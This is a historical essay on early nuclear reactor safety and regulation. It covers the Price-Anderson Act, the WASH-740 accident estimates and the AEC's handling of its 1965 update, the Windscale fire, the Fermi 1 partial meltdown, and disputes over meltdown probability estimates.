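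A refusal to export might only have delayed India. By Knapp's figures, a determined country could have built its own reactor and separation plant for less than $16 million. But his figures applied to countries "reasonably advanced industrially", and India in 1955 would probably have needed longer than most. We can only guess how much longer, and how much the delay would have mattered.

Knapp's three examples don't settle the matter either. Of the three, only Israel is generally believed to have built nuclear weapons, though it has never admitted doing so. The bargain may have restrained the Netherlands and Argentina, but they may have had other reasons not to build a bomb.

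Even the strict plan of 1946 would have shared knowledge. In the final section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants accepted that any system of international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner, but in return they wanted international ownership of everything dangerous. Eisenhower's government gave up the monopoly for much less, although the Soviet Union had already refused the stronger version. Röhrlich's comment that governments later adopted the rules they could agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones, applies here too.

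The consultants described how civilian reactors could lead to weapons 28 years before the 1974 explosion, and Bowie, the Soviet government and Knapp all repeated the warning before CIRUS started up. The United States and Canada accepted the risk because they wanted allies and influence, and because many officials expected the technology to spread anyway. They may have judged badly, but they had seen the danger. The forecasts were wrong about scale. Bowie dismissed research as a minor risk, and the planners who feared hundreds of stolen bombs paid too little attention to the possibility that a research reactor could supply the plutonium for a single bomb.

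## WASH-740: estimating the worst reactor accident in 1957

The American government could accept the weapons risk of civilian reactors on its own authority. But private companies had to agree to build the reactors, and they wanted to know who would pay for a disastrous accident. When the government owned every reactor, it insured itself. In 1954, as Congress prepared to let companies own reactors, Francis McCune of General Electric warned lawmakers that one accident could cost more than everything a company or its insurer owned.

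Insurers usually set their prices from past claims, and there were none for reactors. In 1955 the AEC let ten insurance executives study its records. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the executives concluded that a catastrophe, though remote, would be more serious than anything then known in industry. American insurers had never offered any other industry more than $15 million of cover. They formed three pools to offer about $60 million for each nuclear plant, but would not go higher. Philip Sporn, who ran a large electricity company, pointed out that companies could learn how likely a disaster was only by running reactors, but would not run them without protection against a disaster.

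### The Price-Anderson Act

In 1956 the AEC's staff proposed that the government pay for all damage beyond what private insurance covered, because they could find no sound basis for setting a limit. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had once run an insurance agency, chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. He doubted that Congress would agree to an unlimited commitment. His staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

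The AEC then weakened its own case. Commissioner Willard Libby told the Joint Committee that if a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat released all its fission products, the property damage would be between $50 million and $200 million. Anderson asked why, in that case, $500 million would not be enough. A month later the AEC sent figures for larger plants, up to $900 million for one producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, but the limit did not change.

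A quarrel over a separate reactor bill held up the law for a year. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957, and its main terms were these:

- The owner of a reactor had to hold as much private insurance as the AEC required, which meant about $60 million for a large plant.
- The government would pay claims above that amount, up to $500 million per accident, in return for an annual fee.
- Nobody, including the reactor's designers, builders and suppliers, would owe more than the total of $560 million. If the claims came to more, the victims would have to share the money unless Congress voted extra.
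- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards became a permanent body under the law, and the AEC had to publish its reports and hold a public hearing on every power reactor.

The last of these was Anderson's price for supporting the rest. The AEC had resisted it for months.

Supporters argued that everyone would benefit from nuclear power, so everyone should share the risk. McCune told the committee that without the law, General Electric would stop work on the Dresden power station. Congressman Chet Holifield, the only member of the Joint Committee to dissent, replied that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk, Congress should not gamble with the lives of people in nearby cities. He wanted the first power reactors built on isolated government land and thought protection from claims would encourage companies to take undue risks.

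Holifield's point about incentives was strongest for the very worst accidents. Owners still had a reason to be careful, since they would lose an expensive plant in an accident. But under the law, an accident that did $5 billion of damage would cost the industry no more than one that did $560 million, and the difference might depend on where the owner had built the plant and how strong its containment was.

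### From the core to the casualty list

After Libby's testimony, Anderson asked the AEC for a full study of the damage a reactor accident could do. Officials warned that on several crucial points they could offer little more than "intelligent guesses". The AEC gave most of the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, where the engineer Kenneth Downes led a small team. The team finished in March 1957, days before the hearings on the revived bill. The AEC's report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, is usually known by its document number, WASH-740.

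The team went from the reactor to the public in five steps:

1. Choose a typical plant. Theirs produced 500 megawatts of heat, twice as much as the reactor in the Geneva safety paper of 1955, or 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. It stood near a large body of water and about 30 miles from a major city, and the site boundary was 2,000 feet away.
2. Let it run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products.
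3. Assume that some share of them escapes.
4. Carry the cloud downwind in four kinds of weather (dry or rainy, by day or by night) and with two sizes of particle.
5. Count the people who would receive a lethal or injurious dose, and add up the cost of evacuation, decontamination and lost land.

They considered three releases:

| Assumed release | Deaths | Injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
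| The fission products leave the core, but containment holds them all | none likely | none likely | cost of evacuation and of land that people could not use |
| All the xenon, krypton, bromine and iodine, and 1 percent of the strontium, reach the open air | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 | up to $205,000 |
| Half of all the fission products reach the open air | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 | $500,000 to about $7 billion |

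The figures come from Mazuzan and Walker. The $205,000 is hard to believe beside 13,000 injuries and may be a misprint.

Downes's team assumed a release without trying to show how such an accident would unfold, so they did not have to resolve the unsettled questions about runaways and about molten metal in water. Wellock describes the worst case as a sudden loss of cooling water in which the emergency cooling and the containment both fail. If the containment had worked, the result would have been the accident in the top row.

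The best-known numbers from WASH-740, 3,400 deaths and $7 billion, are the upper ends of the ranges in the table's bottom row. The same release could kill nobody, depending on the weather and the size of the particles. The team chose pessimistic values where they were unsure, but refused to call $7 billion an upper limit because they could imagine an even less favourable combination of conditions.

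WASH-740 had still bounded the problem. It assumed a release of half the fission products, and a reactor could release at most twice that. Most of the remaining uncertainty was about how the cloud would travel and what it would do to people and land, which scientists could study without causing an accident. The study was enough to show that the bill's $560 million limit was too low for the worst case, since it would cover only 8% of $7 billion in damage. Congress had the study before it voted, and Holifield cited it, but the House had trouble keeping a quorum for the debate and passed the bill on a voice vote. The limit, which Ramey had picked as a halfway point in 1956, became law unchanged.

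### Asking the experts

WASH-740 describes three ways to estimate how likely such an accident was. Two were familiar from Hanford. One used the operating record, which was still far too short, and the other used the failure rates of the parts. The team could list relevant factors, such as the way most reactors lose reactivity as they heat up or the slow damage radiation does to metal, but could not put dependable numbers on them.

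That left expert judgement. Some experts refused to give a number because they thought the calculation impossible, and others because a number would suggest more knowledge than they had. A few agreed to state their "feeling" for the odds per reactor-year:

| Accident | Experts' estimates |
|---|---|
| Major damage to the core, nothing escapes from the reactor vessel | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Fission products escape from the vessel, but not from the containment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
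| A major release outside the containment | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |

The experts' estimates for the accident that mattered most to the public differed by a factor of 10,000. WASH-740 acknowledged that the numbers had no demonstrable basis in fact. It called the probability of a catastrophe "exceedingly low" but added, in a passage Wellock quotes, that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

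The table also shows how much the experts relied on containment. The two lower rows, if they are consistent, imply a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 that the containment would fail once fission products had escaped from the vessel. That range is reasonable if the containment fails for an unrelated reason, such as a bad weld, but much too low if a melting core that breaks the vessel can also break the containment, as reviewers feared from 1966 onward.

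WASH-740 did use one of the estimates, the most pessimistic figure for a major release, which was 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. It supposed that 100 reactors were running and that each such accident killed 3,000 people. This gives an average of three deaths a year, or an annual risk of about one in 50 million for each American, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident. The car figure was based on counted deaths, but the reactor figure relied on a handful of opinions. The comparison also averaged the reactor risk over the whole country, though it would fall mainly on people who lived near reactors.

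Insurers, who stood to lose money in an accident, charged far more than the experts' estimates of the odds would have justified. For a power reactor they charged at least $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover, even for the last million, which they would pay only after a very large accident. At that price they would break even if such an accident happened once in 1,000 reactor-years, a hundred times as often as the most pessimistic expert thought. This doesn't show that they believed accidents were that likely, because they had no data and wanted a margin, and they promised to return much of the money after ten years if they had paid out little.

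### How long it takes to verify a small number

It might seem that experience would eventually settle the matter. For very rare accidents it takes far too long. Suppose the true rate is p accidents per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is

(1 − p)^N, or very nearly e^(−pN)

To say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, there must have been so many accident-free years that a rate of p would have produced such a record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−pN) equal to 0.05 gives pN = 3.0, so

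N = 3/p

This is where the three million reactor-years in the Hanford case came from. The requirement looks like this for several rates:

| Rate to be shown (per reactor-year) | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time with 100 reactors | Time with 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 years | 30 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30,000 years | 3,000 years |
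| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 30 million years | 3 million years |

Even this is optimistic, because it treats all reactors as alike and their accident rate as constant. WASH-740 expected neither to hold, noting that engineers were developing several new types of reactor and that old reactors might fail in ways nobody had foreseen.

Such a number could be refuted within decades, even though thousands of years would not be enough to confirm it. If the rate is one in a million, the chance of an accident in the first 10,000 reactor-years is only 1 percent, so a single accident in that time would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

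By about 1970 the AEC's staff nevertheless had an informal goal of no more than one major accident per million reactor-years. The only way to support such a figure was to calculate it from the rates of more common failures, which engineers could count. Fault trees and the large safety study of 1975 came to serve this purpose.

### The update of 1964 and 1965

The Price-Anderson coverage was due to expire in 1967, and in 1964 Holifield asked the AEC for a new version of WASH-740. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) gives the fullest account of what followed. Downes again led the Brookhaven team, and Clifford Beck chaired a steering committee of AEC officials.

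Some of them expected a less severe result, since engineers had seven more years of experience and had added new safety equipment. But the plants had also grown, and Brookhaven now considered a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, five to ten times as large as the one in the 1957 study. The team assumed that its core melted, that the safety equipment failed and that the containment had a large hole in it. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion of damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also lists 45,000 deaths and 100,000 injuries. According to Walker, 45,000 was one early estimate, and the team soon decided to leave casualties out of its drafts because the figures were so uncertain and so likely to cause alarm.

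AEC officials objected that it was pointless to assume every safeguard would fail. A safety specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory complained that Brookhaven had ignored experiments suggesting that less radioactive material would escape. This was a fair scientific objection, though Downes said he knew of no data that would reduce the damage substantially. Another official wanted to replace the worst case with "reasonable accidents", mainly because opponents of nuclear power would quote the larger numbers.

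Brookhaven declined to estimate probabilities, so the AEC turned to the Planning Research Corporation. Its analysts used 1,500 reactor-years of American experience and concluded with 95 percent confidence that the rate of catastrophes was at most one in 500 reactor-years. Wellock points out that this rate would allow two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. But one in 500 is 3 divided by 1,500, the highest rate that could not be ruled out after 1,500 reactor-years without an accident. Any machine with the same record would have received the same figure, however safe it was, and the analysts themselves believed that the true rate was lower.

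A second estimate, based on judgement, some failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, gave an accident probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Even the pessimistic end of that range meant an average of one accident per 100 million reactor-years. The AEC's regulatory staff thought both estimates useless.

The estimates of consequences held up much better than the estimates of probability. Worst-case damage rose from $7 billion in the 1957 estimate to $17 billion in the 1965 one, mainly because the later estimate assumed a larger reactor, so the increase was easy to understand. Over the same eight years the probability estimates spread even further apart, ranging from one in 500 to one in ten million billion, and more study of the same short record could not narrow that range.

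### Why the AEC did not publish it

The AEC now had a dilemma. If Brookhaven assumed that the safeguards worked, the estimated damage off the site would be so small that Congress might ask why the industry still needed Price-Anderson. If it assumed that they failed, the results would frighten the public at a time when companies wanted to build reactors close to cities. Commissioner John Palfrey saw that the AEC appeared to be treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear. He wanted to publish the study.

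The AEC showed the drafts to an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, whose reviewers advised it to send Congress a brief statement instead. In June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident was now even less likely than in 1957 but that the damage could be "substantially more". It gave no figures. Ramey, by then a commissioner, persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on the study. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey told him that no new report existed or was planned. This was true only in the sense that the AEC had never finished the drafts. Congress extended the law for ten years.

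In the AEC's defense, it correctly told Congress the direction of the result in its letter. Walker also thinks that scientists lost no vital insight, since it was obvious that a larger reactor could do more damage if everything failed. He finds the decision to keep the study secret understandable, but also inept and ill-advised. Too many people knew about the study for it to stay secret, and that October Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing it in an article in *The Nation*.

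In 1957 the AEC was willing to publish an estimate of 3,400 deaths, which helped its case for the new law. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that the study showed why the industry needed that law. By 1965 the AEC could get the law renewed without such an estimate, and the officials who decided what to publish were also responsible for the industry's growth. Downes's team had done their analysis honestly but did not control what the AEC did with it.

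The AEC released the drafts in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. The estimate of 45,000 deaths, which Brookhaven had thought too uncertain to include, then reached the public as something the government had concealed for eight years.

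## Windscale and Fermi 1: two accidents preceded by warnings

WASH-740 described a hypothetical release of fission products, because no reactor accident had yet spread much radioactivity beyond the plant site. The first such accident came seven months after the report was finished, on 10 October 1957, when a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Nine years later, part of the core melted in Fermi 1, a power station between Detroit and Toledo. Scientists had warned of trouble with both reactors before they started running.

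### Energy stored in graphite

Windscale's two reactors, or piles, made plutonium for British bombs. Each was a large stack of graphite with horizontal channels that held uranium rods in thin aluminium cans. Fans blew air past the cans and up a chimney about 400 feet high. If a can burst, fission products could get into the air going up the chimney.

Graphite slows neutrons, but the collisions damage it. Knocking a carbon atom out of its place in the crystal takes only a few tens of electronvolts. A fast neutron carries a million or more, so it can start a cascade that displaces many atoms. Some of these lodge between the layers of the crystal, where they store energy like compressed springs. Eugene Wigner, a physicist on the Chicago project, predicted the damage in 1942, and physicists call the stored energy Wigner energy.

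When the graphite warms up, displaced atoms start to move again. Some fall back into place and release their energy as heat, which warms the surrounding graphite and frees more atoms. The process sustains itself if each degree Celsius of warming releases more energy than it takes to warm the graphite by a degree, which is roughly 1.2 joules per gram at the relevant temperatures. If a gram released 500 joules and none of the heat escaped, its temperature would rise by more than 400 degrees.

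A reactor with hot graphite repairs most of this damage as it runs. The graphite at Windscale was fairly cool, especially near the air inlet, so the energy built up.

The British designers knew that irradiated graphite changes shape, and they left room for it. They knew much less about how much energy it would store or how it would release that energy. American scientists had studied the question for years, but the 1946 law that created the AEC stopped them from sharing their results with Britain. In 1952, with both piles in service, the temperature inside a pile that had been shut down rose for no obvious reason. The staff realised that the graphite was releasing its stored energy, known as Wigner energy. From then on they released it deliberately at intervals by gently warming the graphite and letting the heat spread through the pile.

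### The second heating

The operators of Pile No. 1 began their ninth such release on the evening of 7 October 1957. With the main fans off, they ran the pile at low power until the graphite began to heat itself, then shut it down. By the next morning most temperature readings seemed to be falling, and the operators thought the release was dying out before it had reached all the graphite. Some earlier releases had needed a second heating, so they restarted the reactor at about eleven o'clock.

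The operators relied on thermocouples to measure the pile's temperature. The designers had put these where the pile was hottest in normal use, with the fans blowing. During a release the hottest places were elsewhere, so parts of the pile could be much hotter than any reading on the control panel.

The official inquiry concluded that the second heating came too soon and raised the temperature too fast. According to the inquiry, at least one can burst and the uranium inside caught fire. Others have suspected that the fire started in cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which were in the pile to make tritium for hydrogen bombs. The fire smouldered unseen for more than a day. On 10 October, instruments in the chimney detected radioactivity, and the operators blew more air through the pile to cool it, which fed the fire. That afternoon they opened a plug in the wall and saw fuel glowing red.

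The Windscale operators pushed fuel out of the channels around the fire to make a firebreak. They tried carbon dioxide, which did nothing. On the morning of 11 October they pumped in water, although they knew that water on hot metal could produce hydrogen and cause an explosion. There was no explosion, and the fire went out once they had also shut off the air.

Iodine-131 was the main danger to the public. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink it in the milk. Assessors before 1957 had written a great deal about how fission products might escape, but nobody in Britain had fixed a safe level of iodine in milk for such an emergency, so officials had to work one out while the contamination was spreading. They then banned milk from an area that grew within days to 200 square miles, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*, and dairies poured the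 milk away.

A 2007 reassessment by John Garland and Richard Wakeford put the release of iodine-131 at about 1,800 terabecquerels (49,000 curies), more than twice the first official estimate and about 600 times the amount that escaped from SL-1. Estimates of the cancers the fire caused over several decades run from about 100 to 240. Scientists calculate these figures by multiplying small doses by a large population, assuming that even a very small dose carries a proportionate risk. Nobody has counted the actual cases, because so few extra cases would be undetectable among the cancers that occur anyway.

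### Cockcroft's filters

The release would have been worse without the chimney filters. John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research laboratory at Harwell, had insisted on them after hearing that radioactive particles had been found on the ground near a reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Builders had already started the chimneys, so the filters had to go at the top, where they were expensive and awkward to install. People at the site called them Cockcroft's folly. In 1957 they caught much of the radioactive dust, but a good deal of the iodine got through because it can travel as a vapour.

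Cockcroft seems to have been right about the filters, but for a poor reason. The Oak Ridge particles apparently came from a chemical plant rather than the reactor's cooling air. The filters would still catch dust from a burst fuel can whatever had caused the burst, so they did not depend on his being right about Oak Ridge or on anyone understanding Wigner energy. The extra fuel channels at Hanford had also worked without depending on a correct prediction of the specific problem.

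### An inquiry into both man and gear

Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, appointed a committee of inquiry within days, chaired by William Penney, the director of the weapons laboratory that used Windscale's plutonium. The committee sat at the works from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the *Journal of Radiological Protection*'s edition of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. On 29 October, members of Parliament asked the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, for an independent inquiry (Hansard, 1957). Their request was reasonable, since the Authority had in effect set up an inquiry into itself.

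The committee was still fairly frank. Asked in a television interview that November whether man or gear had failed, Penney blamed both the thermocouples and an error of judgment in a standard operation (Reuters, 1957). The committee also found that the physicist in charge had no proper operating manual for a Wigner release and that responsibilities were unclear. Calling the second heating an error of judgment seems a little hard on him, since he had followed a practice that had worked before and his instruments could not show him the danger.

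Macmillan published only a summary because he was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again and feared how Congress would react to the full report. Hansard (1986) records that a member of Parliament was still asking when the government had published it in May 1986, less than two weeks after the Chernobyl explosion. The full report came out in 1988, so secrecy, which had already kept American data on graphite from the British designers, also kept the British findings from other reactor operators.

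### A bold reactor near two cities

At Windscale, the knowledge was scattered, and some of it was in the United States rather than Britain. At Fermi 1, an official committee sent a letter stating its doubts to the people who were about to decide.

Walker Cisler, the president of the Detroit Edison electricity company, led a group of firms called the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC). It planned to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie that would produce 100,000 kilowatts of electricity. A fast breeder uses fast neutrons and makes more fuel than it burns by turning uranium-238 into plutonium. The coolant would be liquid sodium, which carries heat very well but can burn or explode if it touches air or water. About 1,800 people lived within five miles of the site, and two million within thirty.

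The only American precedent was EBR-I, a small breeder in Idaho that had partly melted in November 1955. It produced less than a fiftieth as much power as the PRDC's reactor would. At a meeting the following March, a PRDC physicist described three hypothetical accidents. He had worked out only one so far, in which the sodium boiled away and the core collapsed on itself, and he calculated that it would release as much energy as five tons of TNT.

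On 6 June 1956 the ACRS, the AEC's outside safety advisers, sent the agency its opinion. Mazuzan and Walker reproduce much of it. The committee knew of no fact or calculation that showed the reactor to be unsafe. But it found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the plant could run at that site without danger to the public. It asked for four things:

- a clear demonstration that heating could not raise the reactivity as it had in EBR-I
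- experiments with models, to show that a melting core could not fall together into a new critical mass
- evidence that the containment would survive a meltdown
- faster work on EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder that could serve as a prototype.

The members agreed on the letter but disagreed about how likely the experiments were to give the assurance they wanted. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, put his confidence at about 95 percent. Some of his colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 percent.

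Brooks then wrote again to make an argument he thought the discussion had neglected. He said that new technologies always produce serious surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still affect safety. Experiments can answer the questions people have already thought to ask, but a prototype is mainly useful for finding the others. He added that this was true of industrial reactor projects in general and that it was probably unfair to single out this one.

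### How the AEC decided

The AEC's staff accepted nearly all of this. They agreed that nobody could yet show that the reactor would be safe, and called the jump from EBR-I "of unprecedented magnitude". But they were confident that the company and the AEC would solve the problems before anyone loaded fuel, and recommended a construction permit on that condition.

By then the company had spent eight million dollars and, in mid-June, had sent out invitations to a groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional subcommittee that he intended to be there, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to issue the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the ACRS's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for the whole letter, the AEC would send it only with a request to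 keep it confidential, even though an official had already given the company a copy.

The commissioners voted on 1 August. Murray asked the chairman of the ACRS whether its views had changed, heard that they had not, and voted no. Three others voted yes. One of them, Harold Vance, said that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but that waiting might delay a very important programme. A week later, the ACRS's chairman told his colleagues that the AEC had not really gone against their advice, because it had tied the permit to the experiments. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution".

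### The unions go to court

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a public hearing. Their motives were mixed, since they supported nuclear power but wanted the government, not private companies, to develop it. Senator Anderson, who had quarrelled with Strauss for years, also encouraged them. Their question was still fair, and the 1957 hearing was the first at which the public could hear experts argue about a reactor's safety.

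Hans Bethe, who was advising the company, testified that engineers could detect an instability well before it became dangerous. They would vary the finished reactor's power slightly at 50 to 100 megawatts of heat and measure the response, which would let them predict an instability that would set in at 300 megawatts. Manson Benedict, a cautious member of the ACRS, accepted the principle but thought nobody should try it near Detroit until physicists knew what had gone wrong in EBR-I. Four other members told the unions' lawyer they stood by the 1956 letter. The unions found no nuclear expert willing to testify for them voluntarily after an AEC official warned the agency's consultants that doing so might be illegal.

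The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again, with one sentence changed, in May 1959. In December it found reasonable assurance that such a reactor could operate at the site without undue risk. In May it limited that assurance to "the purposes of this provisional construction permit" and admitted that nobody had positively established that a breeder of this size could run without a credible possibility of a significant release.

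A federal appeals court relied on the added words. Writing for a two-to-one majority in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States*, Edgerton (1960) held that the AEC had to be as sure about safety before construction as before operation. A prediction that science would solve the problem in time was not enough. If a company spent enormous sums first, he wrote, the pressure to let it operate without adequate assurance "will be great and may be irresistible". The company itself estimated the cost at $44 million. The court also ruled that nobody could put a reactor near so many people without compelling reasons, which a law review note, *Atomic Energy Law*, treats as a separate restriction on private reactors.

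The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two on 12 June 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. Both sides accepted that the AEC had to make some finding about safe operation before it allowed construction, but they disagreed about how certain that finding had to be. The majority held that reasonable assurance about a reactor "of the general type proposed" was enough for construction to begin, and that the AEC could make the definitive finding, about the actual design, before operation. It is therefore too simple to say, as people often do, that the Court let safety wait until after construction.

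### The loose plate

Fermi 1 first went critical in August 1963 and was still working up to full power three years later. On 5 October 1966, with the reactor at a small fraction of full power, the operators noticed odd readings, and then radiation alarms went off inside the containment building. The operators shut the reactor down. Fuel had partly melted in two of about a hundred assemblies. The building held the fission products that escaped from the fuel, and no member of the public was harmed.

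Engineers needed more than a year to find the cause, because they had to search the bottom of a radioactive vessel with lights and mirrors on long poles. A piece of zirconium sheet, one of several that lined a cone beneath the core, had come loose. The flowing sodium had carried it up against the fuel, where it blocked the inlets to a few assemblies. Later accounts say that the sheets were a late addition, intended to make a meltdown less dangerous, and were missing from the drawings.

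The accident at Fermi 1 was a very good example of Brooks's point about trivial details. The ACRS had asked mostly about other risks. Fermi 1 did not show the instability that had damaged EBR-I, and the melted fuel did not collect into a new critical mass. The accident also did not test the containment, which had been built to withstand the equivalent of 1,000 pounds of TNT.

It is less clear that the prototype Brooks wanted would have prevented the accident. EBR-II did not produce power until 1964, a year after Fermi 1 had first gone critical, and its design did not include the same lining. Only a close copy of Fermi 1 would have had the same loose sheet. Some members of the ACRS had wanted such a copy built at a remote site, where engineers could have learned the same lesson from the accident with nobody nearby, but it would have cost about as much as the power station.

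The company protected people by running the plant cautiously. The AEC's rules let it raise the power only in steps, so the blocked fuel was producing much less heat and held fewer fission products than it would have after months at full power.

### Why the warnings changed so little

Nobody at Windscale had to decide whether to go ahead despite a clear warning about the fire. By the time the staff understood that Wigner energy was escaping, the piles were running and the government wanted their plutonium. Changing the graphite or the cooling would have meant building new piles. The staff could still change the procedure, but they did so without the instruments to carry it out safely. The government's demand for more material, including tritium, also left little time for experiments on the piles.

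The commissioners in Washington had the ACRS's warning and did not doubt the committee's competence. They agreed with it on nearly all the technical points, but they were more optimistic about the next four years and wanted to show that private industry could develop nuclear power. The letter was also easy to set aside because the ACRS wrote only that nobody could tell whether the reactor was dangerous, which an official who wants to go ahead can read as a list of things to do.

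The harm was greater in England mainly because the Windscale piles had no containment. A chimney connected a burst fuel can to the open air, whereas Fermi 1 had a steel building around the reactor.

### Build first, prove safety later

The AEC's case for starting construction early is stronger than its critics allowed. A new type of reactor has no final design when work begins, so if the law required a final judgment before construction, nobody could build one. The company expected to save several years by doing research and construction at the same time. As with the campus reactor in North Carolina, the public takes on risk only at the second decision, the licence to operate, when the evidence should be better. The Supreme Court added that the company was building at its own risk. If the AEC refused the licence, the owners would lose their money, and the law forbade the AEC to take that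 loss into account.

Justice William Douglas, who dissented, did not believe officials would be so strict with themselves. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side, and "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'". Senator Hubert Humphrey had made the same argument in 1954, when Congress was writing the law. He withdrew an amendment on the subject after the bill's manager assured him, misleadingly as it turned out, that a construction permit and a licence were equivalent.

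Economists would call Douglas's worry the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing a project because of money that can't be recovered. But the problem remains even for officials who never commit the fallacy. Suppose a working plant is worth $60 million and costs $44 million to build. Before construction, it is worth building only if the expected harm from accidents is less than $16 million. Once it is built, the $44 million can't be recovered, so running the plant is worthwhile as long as the expected harm is less than $60 million. Someone who correctly ignores the money already spent will therefore accept almost four times as much risk after construction as before it.

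A rule against considering the company's investment does not solve this problem, because the finished plant, not the money spent on it, changes the comparison. A fixed safety standard would solve it, because the standard would be the same before and after construction. The law required "adequate protection", but this standard was so vague that officials could apply it strictly or loosely without appearing to change it.

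The AEC could have reduced the problem in 1956 by writing the ACRS's demands into the permit as tests the reactor had to pass, with the criteria for failure agreed in advance. Instead, the permit required a final report showing "reasonable assurance" and left the AEC to decide later what that meant. The company promised to do many of the experiments, and some of the results were good, so it is hard to say whether Fermi 1 got its operating licence because the evidence had improved or because the plant had already been built. Edgerton's 1960 prediction that the licence would very probably follow if the permit survived doesn't settle the question, because it is consistent with both explanations.

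## WASH-1400 and the accidents that tested it

The containment building at Fermi 1 contained the accident of October 1966. But that summer, the AEC's advisers had realised that a meltdown might break the containment of the much larger water-cooled reactors that electricity companies were now ordering. If so, public safety would depend on meltdowns being very unlikely, and nobody had a reliable way to calculate their probability.

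### Containment in doubt

The first doubts concerned the pressure vessel, the thick steel tank around the core. In November 1965 the ACRS warned the AEC that a vessel might conceivably burst and send a fragment through the containment. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made such vessels, said the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero". The AEC still drew up stricter guidelines for making and inspecting vessels, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted some of them, according to Walker.

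Meltdowns were a harder problem. In the summer of 1966 the committee reviewed plans for Dresden III in Illinois and for Indian Point II in New York, which would be three times as large as the reactor already there. If a reactor this large lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling also failed, decay heat could melt the core through the vessel and then the concrete floor. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would keep going to China. Molten fuel might also cause a steam explosion that broke the containment building. Manufacturers had reduced the safety margin by enlarging their reactors without enlarging the containment in proportion.

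Neither manufacturer could show how to stop a molten core. General Electric added another emergency cooling system to the Dresden design. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" for Indian Point, but did not rely on it. The ACRS approved both plants and drafted a letter asking the AEC to develop, within two years, designs that could withstand a meltdown. On 8 September the commissioners, fearing the public would misunderstand the letter, asked the committee not to send it and offered to set up a task force instead. The committee agreed, though some members protested.

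The task force recommended making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. The AEC then moved its research from molten cores to emergency cooling, and an industry group declared that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". Wellock quotes Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as later saying that experts had previously counted on containment to keep the consequences of even the worst accident at zero. After 1966, he said, they had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that its probability was very small.

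### One in 400 trillion

A dispute over shutdown systems soon showed the weakness of that argument. About once a year, a fairly ordinary fault at a nuclear power station, such as a loss of the water supply to the reactor, requires the control rods to stop the chain reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand attempts. With 1,000 reactors, this would mean about one failed shutdown a year.

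General Electric claimed that the chance of such an accident was less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, which is at least 40 billion times higher. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's figure "nonsense".

Such a number can only come from multiplying the failure rates of separate parts, which assumes that no single fault can disable them all. Epler had allowed for such a common cause of failure, for example a fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

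Later events supported the outside experts. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed twice within four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, because two circuit breakers of the same type stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. By then American reactors had shut down automatically thousands of times, which puts the failure rate within the experts' range. Westinghouse, not General Electric, had designed the Salem reactor, but all four American manufacturers had argued that such a failure was not credible.

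### How fault trees and event trees work

To estimate the probability of a meltdown, analysts needed a method that tracked how failures depend on one another. Bell Labs had developed one, the fault tree, for the US missile programme in 1962. To build a fault tree, analysts start from the failure of a whole system and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, until they reach parts for which they have data.

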